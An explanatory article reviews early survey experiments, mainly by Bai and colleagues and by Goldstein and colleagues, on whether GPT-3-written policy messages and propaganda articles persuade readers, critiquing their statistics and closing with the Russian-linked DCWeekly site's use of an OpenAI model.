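# Early Experiments on AI-Written Political Messages and Propaganda, 2023–2024

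## What the experiments set out to measure

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in response to an instruction. As these systems improved, researchers, technology companies and governments began to worry that campaigns or foreign states could use them to produce political arguments cheaply and in bulk. How serious this risk is depends partly on whether AI-written text changes readers' opinions, which researchers can measure.

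Two research teams ran some of the first large survey experiments on whether AI-written political text can persuade people. A survey experiment assigns respondents at random to read different texts and then compares their answers. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) tested short messages supporting policies such as a public smoking ban and an assault weapons ban. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested news-style articles and compared them with real articles from covert, probably state-aligned campaigns that originated in Russia or Iran. Both teams used models from GPT-3, the family that OpenAI first released in 2020.

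### The teams and the timeline

The policy-message study was conducted at Stanford University. Its first author, Hui Bai, was a postdoctoral researcher in the Polarization and Social Change Lab, directed by the sociologist Robb Willer, according to *AI's Powers of Political Persuasion* (2023), an article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Jan Voelkel, Shane Muldowney and Johannes Eichstaedt were the other authors. Willer told Stanford University (2025) that the group wanted to know whether AI-written messages could persuade as well as human-written ones. The team also examined the more basic question of whether the AI messages persuade anyone at all, and did not predict which kind of author would do better.

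The propaganda team combined political science with the study of online influence operations. Josh Goldstein worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. His co-authors were all at Stanford: Shelby Grossman and Alex Stamos of the Stanford Internet Observatory, the computer science student Jason Chao and the political scientist Michael Tomz. Stamos had been Facebook's chief security officer. In a policy brief on the work, also titled *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) sum up their purpose as finding out whether foreign actors could use AI to generate persuasive propaganda.

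| | Propaganda articles | Policy messages |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3 (davinci) | GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) and GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) |
| Survey | December 2021 | November–December 2022 |
| First public account | Seminar, April 2023 | Preprint, by February 2023 |
| Journal article | *PNAS Nexus*, February 2024 | *Nature Communications*, July 2025 |

The Stanford preprint, a version posted before journal review, was titled *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade Humans on Political Issues*, a broader title than the final article's. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Can AI Write Persuasive Propaganda?* advertised a seminar where the propaganda team previewed its findings. Washington Monthly's *AI Can Make You Believe Russian Propaganda* (2023) dates the seminar to mid-April of that year.

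The experiments used older models than their journal dates suggest. GPT-3 had been available for more than a year when the propaganda team ran its survey, and OpenAI's next major model, GPT-4, had been out for eleven months when the article appeared. The policy team used a newer model, text-davinci-003, for its gun-control messages. OpenAI released it on 28 November 2022, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025), and Bai and colleagues generated the messages five days later. Their article appeared in a journal two and a half years after that.

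### What earlier studies had measured

Before these two teams' work, most research on AI-written political text measured something other than opinion. One line of work tested whether AI-written news seemed credible. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, gave GPT-2, the forerunner of GPT-3, a sentence or two from a *New York Times* report on the seizure of a North Korean ship and had it write the rest of the article. Respondents found the smallest version's articles much less credible than the original report. They rated those from the medium and large versions about as credible as the original, and in one case more credible.

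Giovanni Spitale and colleagues tested whether people could recognise false tweets and tell AI-written tweets from human ones. They showed 697 people in five countries true and false tweets, some by real Twitter users and some by GPT-3. According to Williams and colleagues, participants could not tell which tweets GPT-3 had written. They also recognised false tweets slightly less often when GPT-3 had written them, scoring 0.89 on those and 0.92 on false tweets by humans.

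Other studies asked people to rate how persuasive a message was. In research on AI-written appeals for COVID-19 vaccination, for instance, participants rated how strongly they agreed that the message gave a reason for vaccination that mattered to them. Bai and colleagues point out that messages with high ratings often persuade better, but that raising a message's rating does not necessarily change attitudes. For example, a reader can admire an argument for a carbon tax and still oppose the tax.

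Credibility and detection also differ from persuasion. An article can pass as ordinary journalism without changing its reader's view of the subject, as Kreps, McCain and Brundage found in a second experiment. They used stories on immigration from the Huffington Post, Fox News and the Associated Press, along with GPT-2 versions of them, and then asked readers about immigration policy. No set of stories changed attitudes. In their own summary of the research, they conclude that sounding credible is "not equivalent to persuasion or manipulation", at least on the topics they studied.

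Kreps and her co-authors had already tested whether LLM-written messages can shift views on policy issues, although Bai and colleagues write in the Stanford paper that research had not yet done so. But Kreps and her co-authors used a weaker model and news stories rather than arguments written to persuade, so their null result left the Stanford question open. Goldstein and colleagues make a narrower claim, that they knew of no study comparing the persuasiveness of AI-written propaganda with a realistic benchmark. The nearest positive evidence came from experiments which had found that a model's autocomplete suggestions could shift the private opinions of people writing with its help.

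### How a persuasion experiment works

To show that a text changed opinions, researchers need to estimate what the same kind of people would have thought without it. They do this by randomly assigning people to read the text or not, then comparing the groups. If people chose their own reading, those who already favoured a smoking ban would probably pick the message that supports one, and their high support afterwards would not show whether the message had any effect. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in party, age and every other trait, including those the researchers didn't measure.

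The experiments measured persuasive effect as the difference in opinion between people who read a persuasive text on a topic and a control group who answered the same question without reading one. In the Stanford experiments, the control group read something neutral, such as a short history of skiing. Goldstein and colleagues instead used each respondent as a control on four of the six propaganda topics and as a reader on the other two. Respondents first gave their views on the four topics without reading anything about them, then read articles on the other two and answered the corresponding questions.

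The Stanford team asked about support for a policy before and after the message, while the propaganda team asked about each claim only once. An invented example shows how this difference affects the calculation. Suppose 200 people rate their support for a new bicycle lane from 0 to 100. Researchers randomly assign 100 of them to read an AI-written message in favour of the lane and the other 100 to read an unrelated text.

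| Invented data | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message | 52 | 56 | +4 |
| Control group | 50 | 51 | +1 |

The persuasive effect is 4 − 1 = 3 points on the 0–100 scale. The control group's 1-point change is subtracted because these people never saw the message, so it could not have caused their change. Had the researchers asked only afterwards, they would have compared 56 with 51 and reported an effect of 5 points, because the readers happened to start 2 points higher than the control group.

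Accidents of this kind shrink as samples grow, and the propaganda team had 8,221 respondents. Asking twice gives more precision for the same number of people, which matters when the expected effect is small. It might also prompt respondents to stick to their first answer or guess the purpose of the study. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded that repeated questions increase precision without altering the effects, and Bai and colleagues rely on that work. Their main analysis used regression to compare the groups' later answers while adjusting for the earlier ones. A simpler check on the change scores, like the subtraction above, gave very similar results.

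Both teams preregistered their experiments, recording their plans for collecting and analysing the data in advance. The Stanford plans are dated 14 November, 5 December and 24 December 2022, and the team reports no deviation from them. The propaganda team's plan included dropping anyone who finished the survey in under three minutes. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to try many analyses and report only the most striking one. It does not ensure that the research question is well chosen, and it does not safeguard the exploratory analyses that most papers add.

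Researchers usually express the uncertainty in an estimate from a sample as a confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, here at the 95% level. If the interval in the bicycle example ran from 0.5 to 5.5 points, the message might have had almost no effect or a fairly large one, but no effect at all would fit the data poorly. If the interval ran from −1 to 7, it would include zero, and the researchers could not rule out that the message had no effect. For comparisons between AI and human authors, the relevant interval is the one around the difference between the two. When that interval is wide, a finding of "no significant difference" may mean only that the study was too small to detect one.

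Demand effects are harder to deal with, because randomisation does not remove them. They occur when respondents give the answer they think the researchers want rather than their own view. Someone who has just read 250 words in favour of an assault weapons ban, and is then asked about such a ban, can guess what the study is about. Someone in the control group, who read about the history of skiing, has no such cue. Bai and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it unlikely that demand effects alone explain their findings. They cite research by Mummolo and Peterson, who found that such effects do not usually occur in online survey experiments, and they call for further tests. The propaganda design could have the same problem, since respondents read an article and then said whether they agreed with its main claim.

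### Scale points and percentage points

The two studies measured persuasion in different units, so the sizes of their main results can't be compared directly. The policy messages moved support by roughly 3 scale points, and the AI-written propaganda raised the share of people who agreed with its claims by about 20 percentage points.

In the invented bicycle lane example, if 20 of 100 readers move from 45 to 60 and the other 80 stay put, the average rises by 3 scale points (20 × 15 ÷ 100). If the researchers instead count everyone above 50 as a supporter, the same answers raise the share of supporters by 20 percentage points. If all 100 readers start at 70 and move to 73, the average again rises by 3 points, but the share of supporters doesn't change. The average reflects the size of every reader's move, while the share reflects only whether readers cross 50, no matter how far they move.

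The Stanford team averaged the answers to five questions, each on a 0–100 scale. It chose such a fine scale because it expected small effects. Goldstein and colleagues offered five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and focused on the percentage of respondents who picked one of the top two. They also calculated an average, coding the answers as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. If 20 in every 100 respondents moved from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree", the percentage agreeing would rise by 20 points, but the average would rise by only 5.

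Similar shifts in average opinion can come with quite different changes in the share of people in favour. In a later experiment, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had people converse with chatbots about one of two policies and scored the same five-point answers by both average and share in favour. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, the chatbots moved average opinion by 0.569 of a step, equivalent to about 14 points out of 100, and the share in favour by 20.3 percentage points. On the minimum wage, the average moved nearly as much, by about 13 points out of 100, but the share moved by only 13.6 percentage points. The choice of measure could also change which model ranked as more persuasive. On the minimum wage, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 moved the average more than xAI's Grok 4 did, but moved the share less.

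Even if the experiments had used a common scale, they would still differ in substance. Most Americans have heard years of argument about gun control, but far fewer are likely to hold a settled view on whether Saudi Arabia committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall, one of the propaganda claims. A single article may strongly influence a reader who has never considered the matter.

### How far human-written messages usually move people

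A 3-point effect is substantial compared with what human persuaders achieve. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and estimated an average effect of zero on the choice of candidate. Their nine new experiments also averaged zero. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested online advertisements with more than 1.1 million total impressions and found a small effect on vote share. They describe an emerging consensus that political messages often have limited effects in general elections and that any effects fade quickly.

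Votes for a candidate are harder to shift than people's answers to a policy question seconds after reading about it, so survey experiments should not be expected to find zero effect. Bai and colleagues report that even in surveys, the best available studies generally find small effects from human-written messages, and they place their own results within the usual range. But effects vary widely between topics. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a 43-second video by a human advocate moved opinion on the tuition question by about 10 points out of 100. The most informative comparison is therefore with human-written text on the same topic in the same survey. Both teams included this comparison, with the Stanford team paying ordinary people to write rival messages for two of its three experiments and the propaganda team using the original articles.

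## The Stanford experiments on policy messages

Bai and colleagues' first experiment concerned a total ban on smoking in public places, a policy that does not split Americans deeply along party lines. The second concerned an assault weapons ban, a far more partisan issue. The third covered four policies: a carbon tax, a child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration.

| | Smoking ban | Assault weapons ban | Four policies |
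|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,203 | 2,016 | 1,610 |
| Sample | Convenience | Politically balanced | Representative by gender, race and age |
| Model | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 |
| AI messages | 50 | 50 | 15 per policy |
| Human messages | 50 | 50 | None |
| Average length, AI | 189 words | 285 words | 281–287 words |
| Average length, human | 158 words | 242 words | – |

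In the smoking and weapons experiments, the researchers randomly gave each respondent one of four kinds of text: a message straight from the model, a message by a human writer, an AI message chosen by another person, or a neutral text. The neutral texts were about moving home, the history of skiing or event licensing in a midsize town. The four-policy experiment used only AI messages and neutral texts.

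### How the team obtained the messages

The researchers asked both the model and the human writers to try their best to write a message of about 200 words (250 in the later experiments) that could persuade a reader to agree with an idea, such as "We should enforce an assault weapon ban." Giving both the same simple request made the tasks comparable and showed what a user with no special skill could get from the model. A campaign would probably do more, such as describing the audience, supplying facts and testing drafts. But elaborate instructions do not always help. When Chen and colleagues told newer chatbots to rely on information, Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more persuasive, while GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

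Using 50 messages per author type limited how much one unusually good or bad text could affect the results. It also left only about six readers for each AI message on smoking, too few to show which messages worked.

The team promised $100 to the human writer whose message proved most persuasive. With 50 writers competing, an average writer's chance at the prize was worth about $2, so the incentive was small. Only people who rated their own support for the policy at 60 or more could write, so the writers were arguing for something they believed. The same rule applied to the curators. For each policy, 300 curators each read five AI messages drawn at random from the 50 and chose the one they thought most likely to persuade. Campaign staff might choose among a model's drafts in much the same way, but one amateur's choice among five texts is a weak filter. Bai and colleagues cite research suggesting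 that laypeople are poor at predicting which political appeals will work.

The AI messages were 19% longer than the human ones on smoking and 18% longer on weapons. Longer messages can contain more arguments, so the experiments do not separate the effect of writing quality from the effect of length. Trimming the AI messages would have removed this difference, but the experiments would then no longer have tested what the model writes on request.

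### Whose opinions the experiments measured

In the smoking and weapons experiments, the team dropped people whose support already exceeded 95 out of 100. Their support could hardly rise, so including them would have made any effect harder to detect. Because the team dropped them before assigning the texts, the comparison between groups stayed fair. However, the results describe people who started at 95 or below, not the whole public. If a third of the public were above 95 and did not change, for instance, an average effect of 3.6 points among the rest would be 2.4 points overall.

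The exclusion may have removed many people. In each of these two experiments, about 43% of those who answered the recruitment notice did not reach the final sample, for all reasons combined. In the four-policy experiment, which had no such cutoff, the figure was about 10%. That experiment still found an effect of about 3 points, so the exclusion cannot account for the persuasive effect as a whole.

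Democrats also outnumbered Republicans by 551 to 219 in the smoking experiment and by 809 to 333 in the four-policy experiment, although the latter sample matched the population on gender, race and age. Only the weapons experiment balanced the parties, and it produced the smallest AI effect. This may be because opinions on guns are hard to shift, but the balanced sample may also have contributed.

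### Effects against the control group

The table gives each persuasive effect in scale points, with its 95% confidence interval.

| | Smoking ban | Assault weapons ban | Four policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI message | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) | 3.15 (2.31 to 3.99) |
| Human message | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) | Not tested |
| Curated AI message | 5.04 (3.26 to 6.82) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.46) | Not tested |

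Every interval lies above zero, and the AI effect appeared in three separate samples, which is good evidence that the messages changed people's answers. The figure for the four policies is an average, so the effect may differ between them. Stanford HAI's article on the preprint named five policies on which AI messages significantly raised support, and automatic voter registration was not among them.

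Human curation probably made the AI messages a little more persuasive, but the evidence is not clear. Although curated messages on smoking have the largest number in the table, 5.04, the direct comparison with uncurated AI messages is less certain. Curation added 1.45 points on smoking (−0.43 to 3.34) and 0.52 on weapons (−0.70 to 1.74). When the team combined the two experiments, the gain was 0.94 points (−0.01 to 1.88), an interval that just includes zero.

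Demand effects could have inflated all of these figures. Bai and colleagues reply that if respondents mainly reacted to the author's evident wishes, the findings would still apply best where a source's views are equally plain, as in campaign advertisements and direct mail. This reply narrows the claim but does less to defend it, because someone reading a campaign leaflet has no researcher to please. Demand effects are less of a problem for the comparison between AI and human messages, since both made the desired answer equally obvious.

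### What "no significant difference" allows

AI messages moved support for the smoking ban 0.26 points more than human messages did, and support for the weapons ban 0.52 points less. Neither difference was statistically significant. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2023) concluded in the abstract of their preprint, *Artificial intelligence can persuade humans on political issues*, that AI messages were "as persuasive as" those by lay humans. The journal abstract uses "similarly effective", which is closer to what the data can support.

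On smoking, the interval for the difference between AI and human messages runs from −1.60 to 2.12 points. The human messages had an effect of 3.36 points, so the AI messages could plausibly have been anywhere from about half as effective to more than one and a half times as effective. On weapons, the interval runs from −1.74 to 0.70, and the human messages had an effect of 2.35, so at the lower end the AI messages might have had only about a quarter of the human effect.

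With intervals this wide, a true difference of 1 point would have reached statistical significance only about one time in five in the smoking experiment and one time in three in the weapons experiment. To show that two kinds of message are equivalent, researchers decide in advance the largest difference they would treat as negligible, then check whether the whole interval falls within that limit in either direction. With a limit of 1 point, neither experiment would show equivalence. The average of the two differences, with more weight on the more precise one, is −0.3 points, with an interval from about −1.3 to 0.7. That interval still includes a human advantage of more than a third of the effect that the human-written messages had on either policy.

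Bai and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The factors were 24.57 for smoking and 22.74 for weapons, so the results were more than 20 times as likely if AI and human messages worked equally well as if their effects differed. A Bayes factor depends on how large a difference the alternative hypothesis predicts, so these may be weaker evidence of a match than they seem. If the alternative assigns high probability to very large differences, it will predict a small observed difference badly, and the Bayes factor will strongly favor no difference.

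A rough recalculation from the published intervals assumes that gaps between AI and human messages typically measure about 1 point (a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1). The Bayes factors then fall to about 1.4 for smoking and 1.5 for weapons, which barely favour equality. Factors above 20 would require a standard deviation of about 20 points in the same calculation, several times the full effect of any group of messages in the study. The published factors are therefore evidence against very large gaps, which the confidence intervals already rule out, but they add little information about gaps of 1 or 2 points.

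Some of the article's other Bayes factors are hard to interpret. Respondents also rated how smart, compassionate and ethical each policy was. AI and human messages differed by 0.12 points (−1.40 to 1.63) on "smart", with a Bayes factor of 48. They differed by 0.11 points (−2.05 to 2.27) on "compassionate". That estimate is almost the same size and less precise, but its reported Bayes factor is far above 10,000.

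The finding that AI messages matched human ones also comes from just two policies, on smoking and assault weapons. Public accounts have obscured this limit. Stanford HAI wrote that AI messages were at least as persuasive as human ones "across all topics". In Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025), Willer described the match as consistent "across a range of policy issues". The wider range of issues supports only the finding that AI messages persuade at all.

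### Which readers moved

In exploratory analyses of the smoking and weapons experiments, Bai and colleagues found that AI messages moved Democrats more than Republicans. The estimated effect was 5.16 points smaller for strong Republicans than for strong Democrats (2.16 to 8.16). Since the average effects were only 1.8 and 3.6 points, strong Republicans probably moved little, if at all. The gap was similar for human messages, at 3.93 points, so it had more to do with the policies or the readers than with AI authorship.

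These experiments cannot show that Democrats are easier to persuade in general. Every message argued for more regulation, a tax, a public benefit or easier voter registration, positions closer to the Democratic Party's than to the Republican Party's. Republicans might have changed their views more if the messages had argued for looser gun laws.

People who already leaned towards a policy also responded more strongly to the AI messages. The effect rose by 0.05 points for each extra point of initial support, so someone starting at 80 would gain about 2 points more than someone starting at 40. The effect of human-written messages showed no such pattern.

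### How readers saw the authors

In the weapons experiment, 94.4% of people who read an AI message thought a human had written it, compared with 94.7% of those who read a human message. Readers still rated AI authors 3.6 points better informed, 3.5 points more logical and 7.3 points less angry than human authors on 0–100 scales, though they rated human authors 9.4 points higher for storytelling. The texts differed in similar ways. People used "I" and other first-person singular words far more often, while the AI messages had longer words and scored higher on a software measure of analytical language.

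To find out whether these impressions explain the messages' persuasive effect, the team ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, here a reader's view of the author. The impression that the author used facts and evidence accounted for an estimated 0.40 points in favour of the AI messages (0.07 to 0.74), and the impression of logical reasoning for 0.38. But seeing the author as original accounted for 0.72 points in favour of the human messages.

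These estimates are weak evidence that readers' impressions of an author caused them to change their minds. The researchers randomised which text people read, but not what they thought of its author. Readers may call an author logical because the message persuaded them, and people who like careful argument may both rate the author highly and be easier to persuade. Bai and colleagues advise caution for this reason. A stronger test would randomly vary a feature of the message itself, for instance by giving readers the same argument with or without a personal story.

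### Persuasion experts and other comparisons

The human writers in these experiments were laypeople, and Bai and colleagues accept that professionals might have done better than the model. They also compared their GPT-3 messages on smoking with messages that GPT-4 wrote in November 2023 from the same request. The language was very similar, so they concluded that the effects they found would probably persist with newer models. This is only indirect evidence, because comparing language does not show whether readers change their minds.

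Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested a newer model against more skilled human writers. They recruited 4,955 Americans, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans, and had GPT-4 and professional political consultants argue for and against three claims: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. In some conditions, GPT-4 wrote in the style of a Democrat or a Republican. Overall, these role-play messages were not significantly more persuasive than plain GPT-4 messages.

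Plain GPT-4 messages outperformed the consultants' by 3.01 points on a 0–100 scale when arguing for the claims and by 2.35 points when arguing against them. The team had not preregistered this comparison. The advantage came almost entirely from right-leaning messages. GPT-4 led by 6.27 points when arguing against vaccine mandates, by 4.14 when arguing that elections are rigged, and by 3.39 when arguing for deportations, although the deportation result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. For left-leaning messages on the same issues, the differences ranged from almost zero to 1.49 points, and none was significant.

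All eight consultants were Democrats, so they were probably arguing against their own views in the right-leaning messages. The Stanford team had avoided this problem by accepting only writers who supported the policy. To check whether the consultants had put less effort into the right-leaning messages, Hackenburg and colleagues compared their length with that of the left-leaning ones. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models*, the right-leaning messages averaged 184 words and the left-leaning ones 188. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the consultants may still have been worse at defending positions they rejected.

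The left-leaning comparison is therefore the fairer one, but its results again do not rule out a difference. On vaccine mandates, GPT-4 led by 1.49 points, and the reported figures imply an interval from roughly −1.7 to 4.6. The consultants also supplied only 18 messages, three for each side of each issue, so a few weak texts could have lowered their average. Professionals normally have more time, work in teams and write in other formats. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could compete with individual consultants at writing short messages, but it did not compare GPT-4 with a full professional campaign.

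Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which divides it by the standard deviation of people's answers. The average was 0.02, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 30, that interval would run from about −1.4 to 2.8 points. Even with all these participants, the average gap could be as large as the effect of a typical Stanford message.

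The average also combines different situations. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation between the comparisons reflects real differences rather than chance, so AI may do better than people in some settings and worse in others. Some studies tested single messages and others tested conversations, and two of the 12 comparisons measured how effective people thought a message was, rather than whether their views changed. The meta-analysis includes the two comparisons by Bai and colleagues and the propaganda experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm either team's work. It does not include the GPT-4 experiment with consultants.

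Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by AI model, topic and format. None made a significant difference alone. Together they appeared to explain 82% of it, but the researchers warn of overfitting, since a statistical model with five explanatory terms can fit 12 data points closely by chance. In this analysis, GPT-3 models persuaded better than GPT-4 models after adjusting for topic and format. These results give little basis for predicting when AI will outperform people.

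*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 percentage points (3.1 to 6.1) in live conversations, where the persuader can answer each objection, unlike in a single written message.

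## Testing GPT-3 against real foreign propaganda

While the Stanford team used lay writers as its benchmark, Goldstein and colleagues tested GPT-3 against six English-language articles, each 151 to 308 words long, that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns linked to Iran or Russia. They chose articles over tweets because the quality of AI text usually fell with length, which made articles a harder test for GPT-3.

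### The articles and their claims

To produce the AI versions, the researchers gave GPT-3 the main point of each original in the propagandist's own words, along with propaganda articles on other topics as a guide to style. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, 18 in all. The researchers discarded outputs only if their length was well outside the range of the human-written articles.

The researchers then summed up each original article in a one-sentence thesis statement of what they believed the propagandist wanted readers to accept. Three of the six concerned Syria: that the United States faked reports of a chemical attack to justify bombing an air base, that it attacked the country to control an oil-rich region, and that Western sanctions caused a shortage of medical supplies there. The others were that US drone strikes in the Middle East mostly hit civilians, that US sanctions on Iran and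 Russia help the United States control European businesses and governments, and that Saudi Arabia promised money for the US-Mexico border wall. Several of these claims are false or debatable. Some articles made more than one point, so the researchers had to judge which was the main one.

The survey company Lucid recruited US adults to match the population on geography and demographics. Each of the 8,221 respondents answered control questions on four randomly chosen topics before reading articles on the other two, only one of which was about Syria. This order prevented the articles from influencing the control answers.

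The experiment could leave people with false beliefs, so the team told respondents afterwards that the articles came from propaganda sources and might contain false information. A separate ethics board considered the risks to society. The researchers reasoned that propagandists probably already knew what language models could do, so measuring the danger was worth the small chance of giving them ideas.

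### How many readers agreed

The table shows the share of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed with the thesis statements, averaged over the six topics. The last column shows each rise over the control group divided by the 23-point rise from the original propaganda.

| Article read | Agreed | Rise in percentage points | Share of the original's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.4% | – | – |
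| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 | 100% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% | 19.1 | 83% |
| GPT-3, off-message articles removed | 45.6% | 21.2 | 92% |
| GPT-3, edited prompt | 46.4% | 22.0 | 96% |
| GPT-3, edited prompt, best of three | 52.7% | 28.3 | 123% |

When no one checked its output, GPT-3's articles had about five-sixths of the effect of the real propaganda. On most topics, each of its articles did about as well as the original. Three articles did significantly worse, one on Syria's oil and two on the border wall.

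The researchers next imitated a propagandist who reads the drafts before publishing them. A person read all 18 articles and found two that did not make the intended claim in either the title or the text. Without those two, agreement rose to 45.6%, and the difference from the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant. In their policy brief, Goldstein and colleagues attribute GPT-3's shortfall to these two articles, but removing them closed only 2.1 points of the 3.9-point gap. As in the Stanford experiments, the remaining difference may be real even though it isn't statistically significant.

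The published averages imply that the two articles scored about 19 points below GPT-3's other articles on the same topics, since removing them raised the overall figure by 2.1 points. That gap is nearly as large as the effect of a typical GPT-3 article, so readers of these two, who did not see the claim, were hardly more likely to accept it.

Another test simulated a propagandist fluent in English. The original articles contained typos and grammatical errors, perhaps because their writers were not native speakers. The researchers corrected the sample articles given to GPT-3 and replaced the excerpt from the original with their own thesis statement. Agreement was 46.4%, one percentage point below the real propaganda. The 52.7% figure counts only the best-performing of these edited-prompt articles on each topic.

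The effects were similar across demographic groups, political leanings and news habits. The Stanford messages, by contrast, changed Democrats' views more than Republicans'. This may be because the parties have clear positions on gun control but no obvious ones on claims about Syrian medical supplies or Saudi money. In Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024), Goldstein cautioned that AI propaganda might change people's choice of candidate less than their views on foreign policy.

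Six original articles are also a small sample of foreign propaganda. The study's confidence intervals account for chance in who took the survey, but not in which articles the team found. Six others might have been harder or easier for GPT-3 to match.

### Who chose the claim

Goldstein and colleagues note that their design could have favoured GPT-3. They decided what each original article was mainly arguing, gave GPT-3 that point to write about, and then measured persuasion by asking readers whether they agreed with it. If they misread an original, GPT-3 would have argued for the claim in the survey question, while the propagandist had argued for something else.

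To address concerns about the choice of thesis, the researchers point to four other ratings that don't depend on it. Respondents judged whether each article seemed trustworthy, whether its author meant to report facts or push a viewpoint, whether it was well written, and whether the author's first language seemed to be English. GPT-3 did at least as well as the original propaganda on all four.

The ratings make it less likely that GPT-3's results came only from a question that favored it. But they measure credibility and style, which Kreps and her co-authors had already shown to be different from persuasion, so the reply does not settle whether the persuasion scores were fair to the human authors. The problem is worst for the edited prompt, where GPT-3 received the same sentence that respondents later rated. Some of the rise from 43.5% to 46.4% may have come from articles matching that sentence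 more closely rather than from better English. A fairer test would have independent readers identify the main point of every finished article, human or AI, and then ask respondents about that point.

GPT-3 could match the original propaganda's ratings without writing as well as a good journalist. Only 38.7% of the originals' readers found them trustworthy, and 52.4% thought they were well written.

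### What agreement measures

The psychologist Tom Stafford (2024) reviewed the paper in his newsletter, *Reasonable People*. He praised its preregistered plan and open data. He was 90% confident that he would get the same result if he repeated the study, but he had doubts about what the result means.

Respondents read an article that made a claim and then said whether they agreed with it. Stafford argues that agreeing is reasonable for someone who had no prior view and has just been told the claim. Agreement may mean little more than accepting that the claim could be true. He asks whether these respondents would bet money on their answers or change their vote, and suspects that most were not much involved in the issues. Demand effects could produce the same pattern.

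The two off-message articles did poorly, which shows that readers responded to the claim itself. We would expect this both from people who were persuaded and from people who were just going along with what they had read, so it does not answer his objection. The average score on the five-point scale showed a similar overall pattern, but it cannot distinguish a lasting belief from a polite answer either.

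Stafford's criticism applies mainly to the size of the effects. Respondents answered the same question whether they had read a GPT-3 article or a human one, so any tendency to answer in line with the text should have raised both figures. The experiment is therefore better evidence that GPT-3 was nearly as persuasive as these six articles than that either kind of text would change the beliefs of 20 in every 100 Americans.

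### Picking the best of three

Stafford rejects the 52.7% figure altogether. The researchers used the survey results to pick the best article on each topic, then reported those articles' results from the same survey. He points out that dropping the low scorers must raise the average, whatever the quality of the writing.

Chance can make one article look more persuasive than others that are equally good. Suppose 46% of all Americans would agree with an article's claim after reading it, and this is true of three articles on the same topic. A survey estimates each figure from a limited number of readers, so the estimates will differ. With 400 readers per article, the standard error, or typical size of these chance errors, is about 2.5 points. The results might be 44%, 46% and 48%. Anyone who picks the article with the highest result will report 48%, even though its true figure is 46%, the same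 as the other two.

On average, the highest of three such estimates is too high by about 0.85 standard errors, or roughly 2 points. Averaging over six topics doesn't remove this error, because the highest estimate is biased upward on every topic.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the published figure, though. Picking winners raised agreement by 6.3 points, from 46.4% to 52.7%, so the articles probably did differ in quality. When they differ, less of the gain is due to chance. Under the same assumptions, chance accounts for less than 1 point if the real differences follow a normal distribution. Stafford therefore seems to go too far when he says the result means nothing. A propagandist who could test three drafts on a large sample would probably find a better one.

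The comparison with human propaganda is still uneven, because GPT-3 had three attempts on each topic and the human author had one. A campaign could likewise order three human-written articles and publish the best. Few propagandists would have survey results to guide that choice. In the Stanford experiments, where people picked messages by judgement alone, the gain from curation was small and uncertain. A better estimate would use half the respondents to choose the best article and the other half to measure its effect.

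Stafford notes that the paper's main claims do not rest on this comparison, but accounts for a wider audience featured it prominently. Stanford HAI opened its article by saying that, "with a bit of prodding", AI propaganda is more effective than the human kind. In the same article, Tomz described the nearly 53% figure as the result of editing the prompts and discarding articles that missed the point. In the experiment, discarding off-message articles brought agreement to 45.6%. The higher figure required knowing which articles had persuaded the most people, which goes beyond the routine editing his description suggests.

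### A propaganda site that adopted AI

Five months before the propaganda study appeared in a journal, a Russian-linked website had begun using an OpenAI model to write its articles. The site, DCWeekly, posed as a Washington news outlet, with invented journalists and photographs taken from real people. The BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it in December 2023. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,889 articles from the site's archive, covering April to November 2023, to study what changed when it adopted AI.

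Before 20 September, the site copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site. From that day, its stories had new wording but the same facts and pictures as reports on Fox News or in Russian state media. The operators also failed to check what they published, leaving direct evidence that they had used a language model. Linvill and Warren (2023) report in *Infektion's Evolution* that fewer than 1% of the stories still contained part of the model's instructions, which told it to hide the source and, in some cases, to favour Republicans or take a cynical tone about US support for Ukraine. A note in one article named GPT-3 as the author.

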